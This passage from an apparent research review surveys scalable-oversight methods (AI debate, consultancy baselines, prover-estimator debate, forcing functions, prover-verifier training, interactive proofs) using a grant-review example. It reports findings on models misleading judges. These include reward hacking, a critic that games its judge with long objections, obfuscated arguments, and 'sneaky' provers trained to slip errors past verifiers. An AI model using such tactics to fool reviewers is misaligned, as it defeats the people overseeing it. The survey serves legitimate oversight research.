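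In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which many people had made up their minds. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who judged factual claims before and after hearing from GPT-4o.

| Judges | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
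| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points, but its advantage over consultancy was clear only among people with mainstream views. When a lone adviser argued against judges who had started with the correct answer, only 49% of them kept it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested 507 people across five formats, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser. They judged claims about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as early supersonic aircraft. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance.

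The improvement within the debate group is better evidence for debate than the final scores. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and a nine-point gap between groups that small could also be chance. Debate judges were still wrong 42% of the time, far more often than Khan and colleagues' human judges. One likely reason is that the debaters had no shared passage to quote, so judges had much less to check claims against. The judges' false beliefs and the harder subjects could also explain the difference.

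Carro and colleagues got mixed results when language models did the judging. When given no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (p = .068), and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models had less room to improve because they started with much higher scores than people did, but that doesn't explain why some models got worse. Rahman and colleagues had been more optimistic about AI judges, which scored 78.5% after a debate when given human-like profiles, compared with 70.1% for people. A developer who plans to replace human judges with cheaper models should test those models first.

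### An adviser who has to be wrong half the time

Most of these comparisons favour debate partly because researchers make the consultant defend the wrong answer in half the sessions. No sensible organisation would use such an adviser. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that beating this consultant shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues concede that this form of consultancy is probably a weak baseline.

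Rahman and colleagues' results allow an estimate of how much this matters, because they report consultancies separately by whether the adviser was right. Combining their groups gives the following rates.

| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reaches the right answer in consultancy | 84% | 37% |
| Judge reaches the right answer in debate | 70% | 70% |

The debate row has the same figure twice because every debate includes one adviser on each side. If a lone adviser is right with probability a, the judge's accuracy in consultancy is

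0.84 × a + 0.37 × (1 − a)

This equals debate's 70% when a is about 0.70. With a more accurate adviser, consultancy would give more correct decisions, assuming that judges reacted to it in the same way. (They might not, since people who know that an adviser is good will probably trust it more when it is wrong.)

Suppose the foundation's AI is right on 900 of 1,000 proposals. At these rates, with an opponent added, the officer would catch 33 more of the AI's 100 errors but also overrule 126 more of its right recommendations. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

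Open consultancy is a fairer test because the adviser argues for the answer it chose. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues approximated it by keeping only the sessions in which the assigned answer matched the one the model would have chosen. On text questions without a hidden passage, the model chose correctly 84% of the time, but judges were about equally convinced whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, where an opponent challenged the model's answer, judges did somewhat worse when the model was right but much better when it was wrong. On hidden-passage questions, judges were more accurate overall with the lone adviser, as the arithmetic above predicts for an adviser that is right 88% of the time.

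Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose to stop scoring the judge and instead measure how much an adviser gains by telling the truth:

agent score difference = ln(p_true) − ln(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives the adviser's answer when the adviser defends the truth, and p_false is the probability when it defends a falsehood. If those are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. A judge who always believes the adviser gives a difference of zero, even if today's advisers are honest and the judge is therefore usually right. The measure is useful for training because an adviser that is rewarded as much for lying as for telling the truth has no incentive to be truthful.

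Rahman and colleagues' judges followed a lone adviser 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. Using those rates in place of probabilities gives about 0.29 for consultancy and 0.85 for debate, so debate still has the advantage under the changed measure. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' own test also favoured debate, but it used only 100 school mathematics problems and one judge, GPT-4o mini. In that test, consultancy did worse than having the judge answer alone.

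An opponent also does not have to object every time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared open consultancy with a debate format in which one model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution, while a critic could either agree or disagree. A weaker model judged both formats.

Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as before. The critic's freedom to agree may explain why judges didn't reject many more right solutions, since a critic who must always object has to attack those too.

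In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the solution much less after the critique. In the nurse-scheduling experiment, explanations similarly drew human staff's attention away from the shift plan. Five pairings can't establish a general rule, but the pattern suggests testing in advance whether a critic knows more than the judge and whether the judge will check its claims. Elasky and colleagues also found that further rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough.

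### A critic during training

If an opponent helps judges catch errors, it might also stop a model from learning to mislead them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker Gemini model approved its answers. Without a critic, the judge approved more and more answers while fewer of the answers were correct, much as in Wen and colleagues' experiments with people. They then added a critic that earned whatever approval the answer lost. With the critic, the match between the judge's verdicts and the truth stayed roughly steady for much longer, and the accuracy of the answers did not decline after its peak.

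The best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. Steady accuracy during training matters more than the two-point difference, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

But in early runs the critic also learned to mislead the judge. The judge favoured longer objections, so the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every case. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain a complicated error. An organisation that adds a critic to its review process has to check the objections as well as the rationales.

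### Errors that neither side can find

An honest opponent may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. *Debate update*, a 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano, describes how dishonest debaters can exploit this with "obfuscated arguments". These arguments have many steps, nearly all of them correct, and neither debater can locate the faulty one.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a huge number used in cryptography. A quick test proves that it has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater who denies this can pick some number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without knowing where a factor lies. A debater who could tell at every step could factor the number, which nobody has publicly done. The halving method that worked for counting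 primes fails here because it relies on the honest debater always being able to tell which half is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano consider this example simplified because a judge might notice that the dishonest argument relies on a much harder problem. They also saw such arguments in debates between people about physics questions, where the sound and unsound versions looked alike. The honest debater says there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. If one step in 100 is false, a judge who checks five steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it.

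Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what each side has to do:

1. A prover gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims.
2. An estimator states how probable it is that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left.

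The prover earns more the further the estimator's probability is from the truth, but only if the prover correctly says whether that probability is too high or too low. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, so the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again among ten smaller claims, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing unless it can point to a specific mistake in the estimates, whereas in ordinary debate the opponent loses if it can't find the flaw.

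Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. An honest estimator can, on average, keep a dishonest prover from profiting, even if nobody can settle the subclaims, and needs computing effort comparable to the prover's. An honest prover can beat any estimator, but only if it can answer every subclaim correctly and has a stable argument. An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts create only limited doubt about its conclusion:

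chance that the conclusion fails ≤ ρ × (largest chance that any one subclaim is wrong)

A smaller ρ means a sturdier argument. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of the favourable ones would have to be wrong to erase the majority, so ρ = 4. In a chain of ten steps that must all hold, a 10% chance of error in each can add up to certain failure, so ρ = 10. A long causal story is such a chain, and each additional necessary step makes it more fragile.

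This fragility matters because the theorem guarantees the honest prover an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument can be broken down and the final round is worth up to 1. With d = 3, that is 1/256 for the drug argument and 1/10,000 for the ten-step chain. The estimator has to be extremely precise to tell such a small honest reward from a dishonest one, and more precision takes more computing. When the only available argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it even if it is correct.

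The proof also assumes that people judge the final small claims correctly and that training leads both sides to near-optimal strategies. The resources the estimator needs grow exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step, so each step can split an argument into only a few parts. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. The result is a reason to build and test such a system, but it doesn't predict how well a programme officer would do with one.

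### A debate between two good stories

None of these experiments tested story form by giving one group of judges a story and another the same claims as a list. The human and AI advisers mostly wrote free prose. Carro and colleagues told their advisers to keep to a coherent line of argument, but they gave this instruction to both debaters and consultants. The results therefore concern the value of hearing an opponent, whatever form the arguments take.

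Pennington and Hastie's mock trial gives some reason to expect an opposing story to matter. Presenting its evidence in story order gave a side a large advantage only when the other side's evidence was out of order. A debate could remove that advantage by giving the programme officer one story about the lost statistician and another about the late ethics approval.

To test this, researchers could write the same facts and causal claims as lists and as stories, and show them to judges with either one adviser or two opponents. Each adviser would be right in half the cases, and judges could look up the facts. The results would help to separate three possibilities:

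| Why stories might cause missed errors | With one adviser | With two opponents |
|---|---|---|
| The reader has no rival account | Stories worse than lists | No difference |
| Story form weakens scrutiny generally | Stories worse than lists | Stories still worse |
| Stories don't cause missed errors | No difference | No difference |

The researchers should ask judges to write down their objections before the opponent speaks. That would show whether judges who hear only one story produce fewer objections, which none of the debate studies measured. They should also record the judges' confidence, because the mock jurors who heard two ordered stories were the most confident in their verdicts.

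Some cases should have two good stories that are both false. If a supplier's bankruptcy delayed the last project, an officer who hears only about the statistician and the ethics approval may choose the better story and stop looking. Including such cases, with "neither" as a possible answer, would test whether debate makes people examine the evidence or only helps them choose between the accounts they are given.

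## Tests of ways to keep reviewers checking

An opposing adviser can supply objections, but the reviewer still has to check them. Organisations can try to encourage checking by changing the reviewer's task, the explanation, the model's training or the rules for accepting an answer.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

Doctors sometimes use a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" to interrupt a hasty judgement. Psychologists call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with AI advice, because they suspected that people rarely analyse individual explanations and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence.

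Researchers showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time suggested replacements, with figures for the carbohydrate reduction and the similarity in flavour. Some people saw this advice at once. Others saw it only if they clicked a button, only after 30 seconds, or only after giving their own answer, which they could then revise. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove.

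| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions reduced overreliance by 16 points but left overall accuracy almost unchanged. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, so the 19-point gain on those meals would by itself have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points. Overall accuracy rose by only 1 point, which implies that accuracy on the other meals fell from roughly 72% to 67%. Discernment still improved, from about 8 points to about 19, so people did more than just resist the AI's advice.

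When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing function still did far worse than people who had no AI. The three forcing functions did not differ detectably, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making people judge first over making them wait briefly. When people also had to choose the best replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

People found the forced versions more complex, and those who liked and trusted an interface more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. The benefit was larger among people who enjoy hard thinking, whose fully correct answers on the AI's mistakes rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, they rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much disruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse.

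Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy hard thinking. The 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports more success from giving people only part of an explanation. In its two experiments, 474 people looked for shortest routes or corrected spelling and grammar. In the skin-photograph experiment, people also did better on the cases that the AI got wrong when they judged first.

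To judge first, the programme officer would read the file and write down a provisional verdict, including a reason for the last project's delay, before opening the AI's rationale. If coherence is what misleads reviewers, this should help, because the officer would already have an explanation to compare with the AI's. But it would also take up most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

### Warnings, highlighting and hidden answers

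Committing to an answer first doesn't make people immune to bad advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had about 400 people answer every question alone before seeing advice from GPT-4o. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. One group saw ordinary advice with an explanation, and the others saw one of three altered versions:

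- a fixed reminder to verify the information, because the AI might not know the full context
- red and pink highlighting on words that the model had been unsure about
- an argument that implied the answer without stating it

Half of the advice on the logic questions was right. The table covers only cases where it contradicted the person's first answer.

| Logic questions | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Discernment |
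|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a warning | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With an implied answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

More than half the time, people who saw ordinary advice abandoned their own answer for a wrong one. They had some reason to doubt themselves, since only 36% of first answers were right.

Of the three changes, only the plain warning significantly improved the researchers' main measure, the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice (p = .04). That result is fragile, because it comes from two logic questions and is one of 36 comparisons across both tasks. The warning did not significantly improve the same measure on the jar task, and none of the changes detectably improved final accuracy on either task. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed warning to lose its effect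 once people have seen it many times.

Highlighting made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful. It may also work poorly for stories, because it marks words to which the model assigned low probability rather than claims that are likely to be false. In a coherent story, each sentence makes the next easier to predict. The statement that the work stalled might therefore go unmarked even if it is false, because it follows naturally from the loss of the only statistician.

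When the AI only implied its answer, people had to work out what it was recommending. In the jar task, where they had to finish a calculation, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people given ordinary advice, relative to their first attempt. Many ignored the advice altogether, even when it would have helped.

Any measure also has to keep working when reviewers repeat the task many times. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues had 47 people identify occupations from 50 short biographies, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Among those who did all 50 in one sitting, the average time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10. In three of the four conditions, overreliance rose by about 1.5 points with every five biographies. Dividing the work into short sessions did not clearly help. The study is small, but it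 suggests that programme officers may read rationales less carefully as the day goes on.

### Reasons for and against

A simpler alternative to debate is to show the AI's reasons for and against a claim side by side. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested this with 80 people, each of whom judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check. ChatGPT's ordinary explanations supported a single verdict, which was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows people's accuracy separately for right and wrong verdicts.

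| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| AI's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| AI's reasons for and against | 73% | 56% |

Seeing reasons on both sides raised accuracy by 21 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when the AI was right. The two effects cancel out if the AI is right 60% of the time. With a more accurate AI, two-sided reasons lead to fewer correct decisions overall, about 6 points fewer at ChatGPT's accuracy of 78%.

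People given the Wikipedia passages did about as well as those given two-sided reasons when the AI was wrong, and no worse when it was right. But they took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with 1 minute for people given the one-sided explanation. Each condition had only 16 people, so small differences in the table mean little.

Some of the benefit of two-sided reasons arose because ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for its assigned side and conceded the point. Si and colleagues found that about 27% of the reasons people gave for their judgements involved both sides reaching the same answer. A current model can argue fluently for either side, so reviewers would lose that clue. Recchia and colleagues later found a similar trade-off with GPT-4.

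A rival explanation of the late project could help the officer only if it is a serious one. If the AI has to produce an opposing case for every proposal, many of those cases will be weak, and the officer may learn to skip them. If the competing explanations are equally persuasive, the officer still has to check the file to choose between them.

### When checking is worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes overreliance as a choice, rather than the lapse in thinking that forcing functions are meant to correct. In this account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain, often without noticing, and accept the AI's answer if checking doesn't seem worthwhile.

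A simplified formula captures the idea. People check if

chance the AI is wrong × chance a check reveals it × value of catching the error > cost of checking

Suppose the programme officer expects the AI to be wrong 30% of the time, a check would reveal half of its errors, and catching one is worth an hour's work. A check is then worth 0.30 × 0.5 × 60, or 9 minutes. If checking means reading the file for 40 minutes, the officer will accept the verdict without checking. If page references cut the check to 5 minutes, the officer will do it. But if the AI improves and is wrong only 10% of the time, a check is worth only 3 minutes, and even 5 minutes will seem too long. On this account, checks have to become quicker as AI becomes more accurate, or people will stop making them.

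The account predicts that an explanation will reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation makes the answer much easier to check. People can check the answer to an easy task without help, and an explanation doesn't save them any work if following it takes as much effort as doing the task.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions with mazes. People had to pick the real exit out of four, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall.

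The drawn path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, but made no detectable difference in small and medium ones. A written version of the same path ("left, up, right") led to more overreliance than the drawing in both medium and large mazes, and did no better than giving the answer alone. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong answer, though the colour more or less revealed that the AI had made a mistake. In another experiment, a larger payment for right answers also reduced overreliance, as the account predicts.

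The written directions slightly resemble a story because they are a sequence of steps leading to a conclusion. They contained the same information as the drawing, but readers had to translate each word into a move. The evidence is that they failed to help, though they did not increase overreliance compared with the answer alone.

A story-shaped explanation can make an answer easy to understand without making it easier to check. The grant story takes a few seconds to read, but an officer who doubts that the departure caused the delay still has to search the whole file. The grant story also contains no visible error, whereas every wrong explanation in the maze experiments contained one by design.

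### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Developers can also try to train models to give answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for right answers. The model became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its working eventually became almost unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate.

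The researchers then tried a different method, which uses a much smaller model as a verifier:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. The large model, called the prover, writes new solutions. Half the time its instructions are to be helpful, and it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. The other half, its instructions are to be sneaky, and it earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
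3. A new verifier trains on a mixture that includes these solutions, and the process repeats.

In Wen and colleagues' experiments with human approval, the source of the reward stayed the same while the model learned to exploit it. Kirchner and colleagues instead kept training the verifier on the latest convincing mistakes. To test the verifiers, they trained separate models to fool them. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Verifiers with a thousandth of that power remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fifth round.

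The human contractors also judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those from the untrained model, and more of them were correct. But the model solved fewer problems than the one trained only for right answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

In a pilot study with design flaws, the same training also made the sneaky solutions better at fooling people, because their mistakes became smaller and more local. If the result holds up, anyone who obtained the trained model could ask it for solutions with mistakes that are unusually hard to spot.

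The method needs problems with known answers, and there is no answer key for grant proposals. The verifier's size also matters. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and when the two had equal power, the verifier didn't become harder to fool. A careful reader can usually find the wrong step in a mathematics solution from the text alone, but would have to check the file to find the error in the grant story.

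### A review made of separate checks

Once a model is trained, a reviewer can also question it about its finished answers. In *Self-Proving Models* (Amit and colleagues, 2025), a fixed program asks the questions. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces that program with a person, who may get tired and make mistakes.

An interactive proof is a procedure from computer science in which a powerful prover, who may be lying, must convince a weaker verifier by answering questions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an AI that claims its conference schedule has no clashes. Before asking the AI anything, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, for example that no speaker has two sessions at once. The organiser then picks a requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records.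 If the schedule breaks that requirement, the check fails whatever the AI argues.

The procedure aims to keep two kinds of error below chosen limits:

- **False acceptance.** The reviewer accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the AI writes.
- **False rejection.** The reviewer rejects a true claim from an honest AI with probability at most γ.

The reviewer keeps a running score that starts at 1. A single failed check means rejection. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/p, and the reviewer accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ. Here p is the highest chance that a check passes a false claim:

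p = 1 − c × (1 − q)

In this formula, c is the lowest chance that the reviewer carries out a check correctly, and q is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the reviewer does. If c is 80% and q is 25%, then p = 1 − 0.80 × 0.75, or 40%.

One such check is weak evidence, but several together can be strong. If each independent check passes a false claim 40% of the time, the chance that five checks all pass it is

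0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.01024, or about 1%

Each pass multiplies the score by 2.5. If the foundation wants δ to be 2%, the score has to reach 50. Four passes give about 39 and five give about 98, so the officer needs five.

Each extra check makes a true claim more likely to be rejected, because it adds another chance for a mistake. If the AI always answers properly but the officer carries out each check correctly only 80% of the time, a true claim is guaranteed only about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of passing all five. The actual chance could be higher, because a true claim may still pass a check done incorrectly. To guarantee a 90% chance, the officer would have to carry out each check correctly about 98% of the time.

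Random checks can also be inefficient. If a schedule must meet 100 requirements and breaks one, each random draw has a 1% chance of finding the broken one, so the organiser would need about 300 draws to cut the chance of missing it to 5%. Checking all 100 would be quicker, and an organiser who made no mistakes would be certain to find it. For a rationale as short as the grant story, an officer should check every claim.

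### How one story can defeat five checks

The 1% figure depends on the checks being independent. Suppose the officer reads the whole grant story and then asks the AI five questions about it, such as whether the timing fits, whether the analysis depended on one person, and whether anyone else could have done it. Each answer is based on the same account of the missing statistician, so an officer who believed that account will probably believe all five answers.

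Imagine that the story wins the officer over completely 30% of the time, in which case a false claim passes every check. The rest of the time, the officer stays sceptical and a false claim passes each check with a probability of one in seven. Taken alone, each check still passes a false claim 40% of the time:

0.30 + 0.70 × 1/7 = 0.40

But the chance that a false claim passes all five is now

0.30 + 0.70 × (1/7)⁵ = 0.30004, or about 30%

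Five checks that look as strong as before let through about 29 times as many false claims. The problem appears at the second check, which lets through 79% of the false claims that passed the first.

Zhang and colleagues' proof requires the limit on the chance of passing a false claim to hold after every possible conversation up to that point. This gives the same protection as independent checks, which the proof doesn't assume. In this example the limit is 40%, and the story pushes the chance above that after a single pass. The conference organiser avoids this by writing the list beforehand and comparing the AI's answers with records that the AI can't change. The officer could do something similar by deciding what to look up before reading the story. The AI's answers to further questions might suggest where to look, but they shouldn't count as evidence.

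Each claim could also go to a different person who hasn't seen the story. In 2020 experiments described by Zhang and colleagues, Saunders and colleagues showed each judge only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable. People may be unable to judge one step of an argument when they see too little of the rest.

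No one has yet tested the procedure with human reviewers. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another about its answers to difficult science and general-knowledge questions. Answers that the questioning model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others. The simulations don't show how reliably a person would carry out the checks, and both limits depend on that reliability.

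### The grant story as separate claims

A foundation could apply the same idea by asking for the rationale as a table of claims, each with its evidence. The grant story would look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The last project lost its only statistician in its second year. | Annual report, page 12 |
| The departure stalled the work. | None given |
| The project finished fourteen months late. | Final report, page 3 |
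| The stall made it late. | None given |
| The new proposal relies on the same kind of analysis. | Proposal, page 6 |
| The new proposal names no statistician. | Proposal, page 9 |
| The new project will stall the same way. | None given; depends on the second and fourth claims |

The table shows that all four facts have evidence and none of the three causal claims does, though it adds nothing to the argument. In terms of the cost-benefit account, it makes the facts easy to check and replaces the officer's vague doubt about the story with a specific search for any other reason for the delay.

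Converting the story into a table badly could make matters worse. Software that splits a text into facts might list the four true ones and drop the links between them, so everything in the table would check out. An AI that has to fill every row might also cite a real page that doesn't support the claim, such as a report that gives the date of the delay but not its cause. The officer would need to check that each page exists and supports its claim.

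None of the experiments described so far tested whether reviewers miss fewer errors with a table like this one than with a story, but researchers have tested some of the table's parts. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources, even though it didn't explain how those sources supported the answer. Si and colleagues had a less encouraging result when they added Wikipedia passages to an AI explanation and marked which passage each statement came from. People's accuracy when the AI was wrong rose from 35% to 43%, a difference that could be chance, and stayed below the 54% they reached with the passages alone. The prose explanation may have shaped how people read the passages.

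That suggests testing the table with and without the story above it. If people catch more errors with the table alone, removing the story would be better than attaching evidence to it.

### What people read in the tests

*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) noted that forcing functions had proved useful in decision tasks, which left open whether they would work for people who rely on AI-generated text to write their own. The evidence for nearly all of these measures has a similar gap, because none of the main tests used explanations that clearly meet the strict definition of a story.

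| Measure | What people read in the main test | Evidence for story-shaped explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first, delay, advice on demand | Food replacements with two figures each | Inferred |
| Warning, highlighting, implied answer | Written arguments and calculations | Tested on prose, not on stories |
| Reasons for and against | Short paragraphs about facts | Tested on prose, not on stories |
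| Explanations that are easier to check | Paths through mazes | Inferred |
| Training for checkable solutions | Worked mathematics problems | Inferred |
| Interactive proof | Nothing, since no people took part | Inferred from a proof |
| Claims with evidence attached | Prose with sources or passages | Parts tested on prose |

These results are more likely to extend to stories for some measures than for others. If an officer forms a view before reading any explanation, it should matter less whether the explanation is a story. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that questions designed to make people reason about an AI's answer can help them tell flawed claims from sound ones, and an officer could answer such questions about a story as easily as about a list. The results for general warnings are harder to extend, because such a warning doesn't identify which part of the explanation to doubt. An officer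 might respond by confirming the four facts in the grant story and never question its causal claims.
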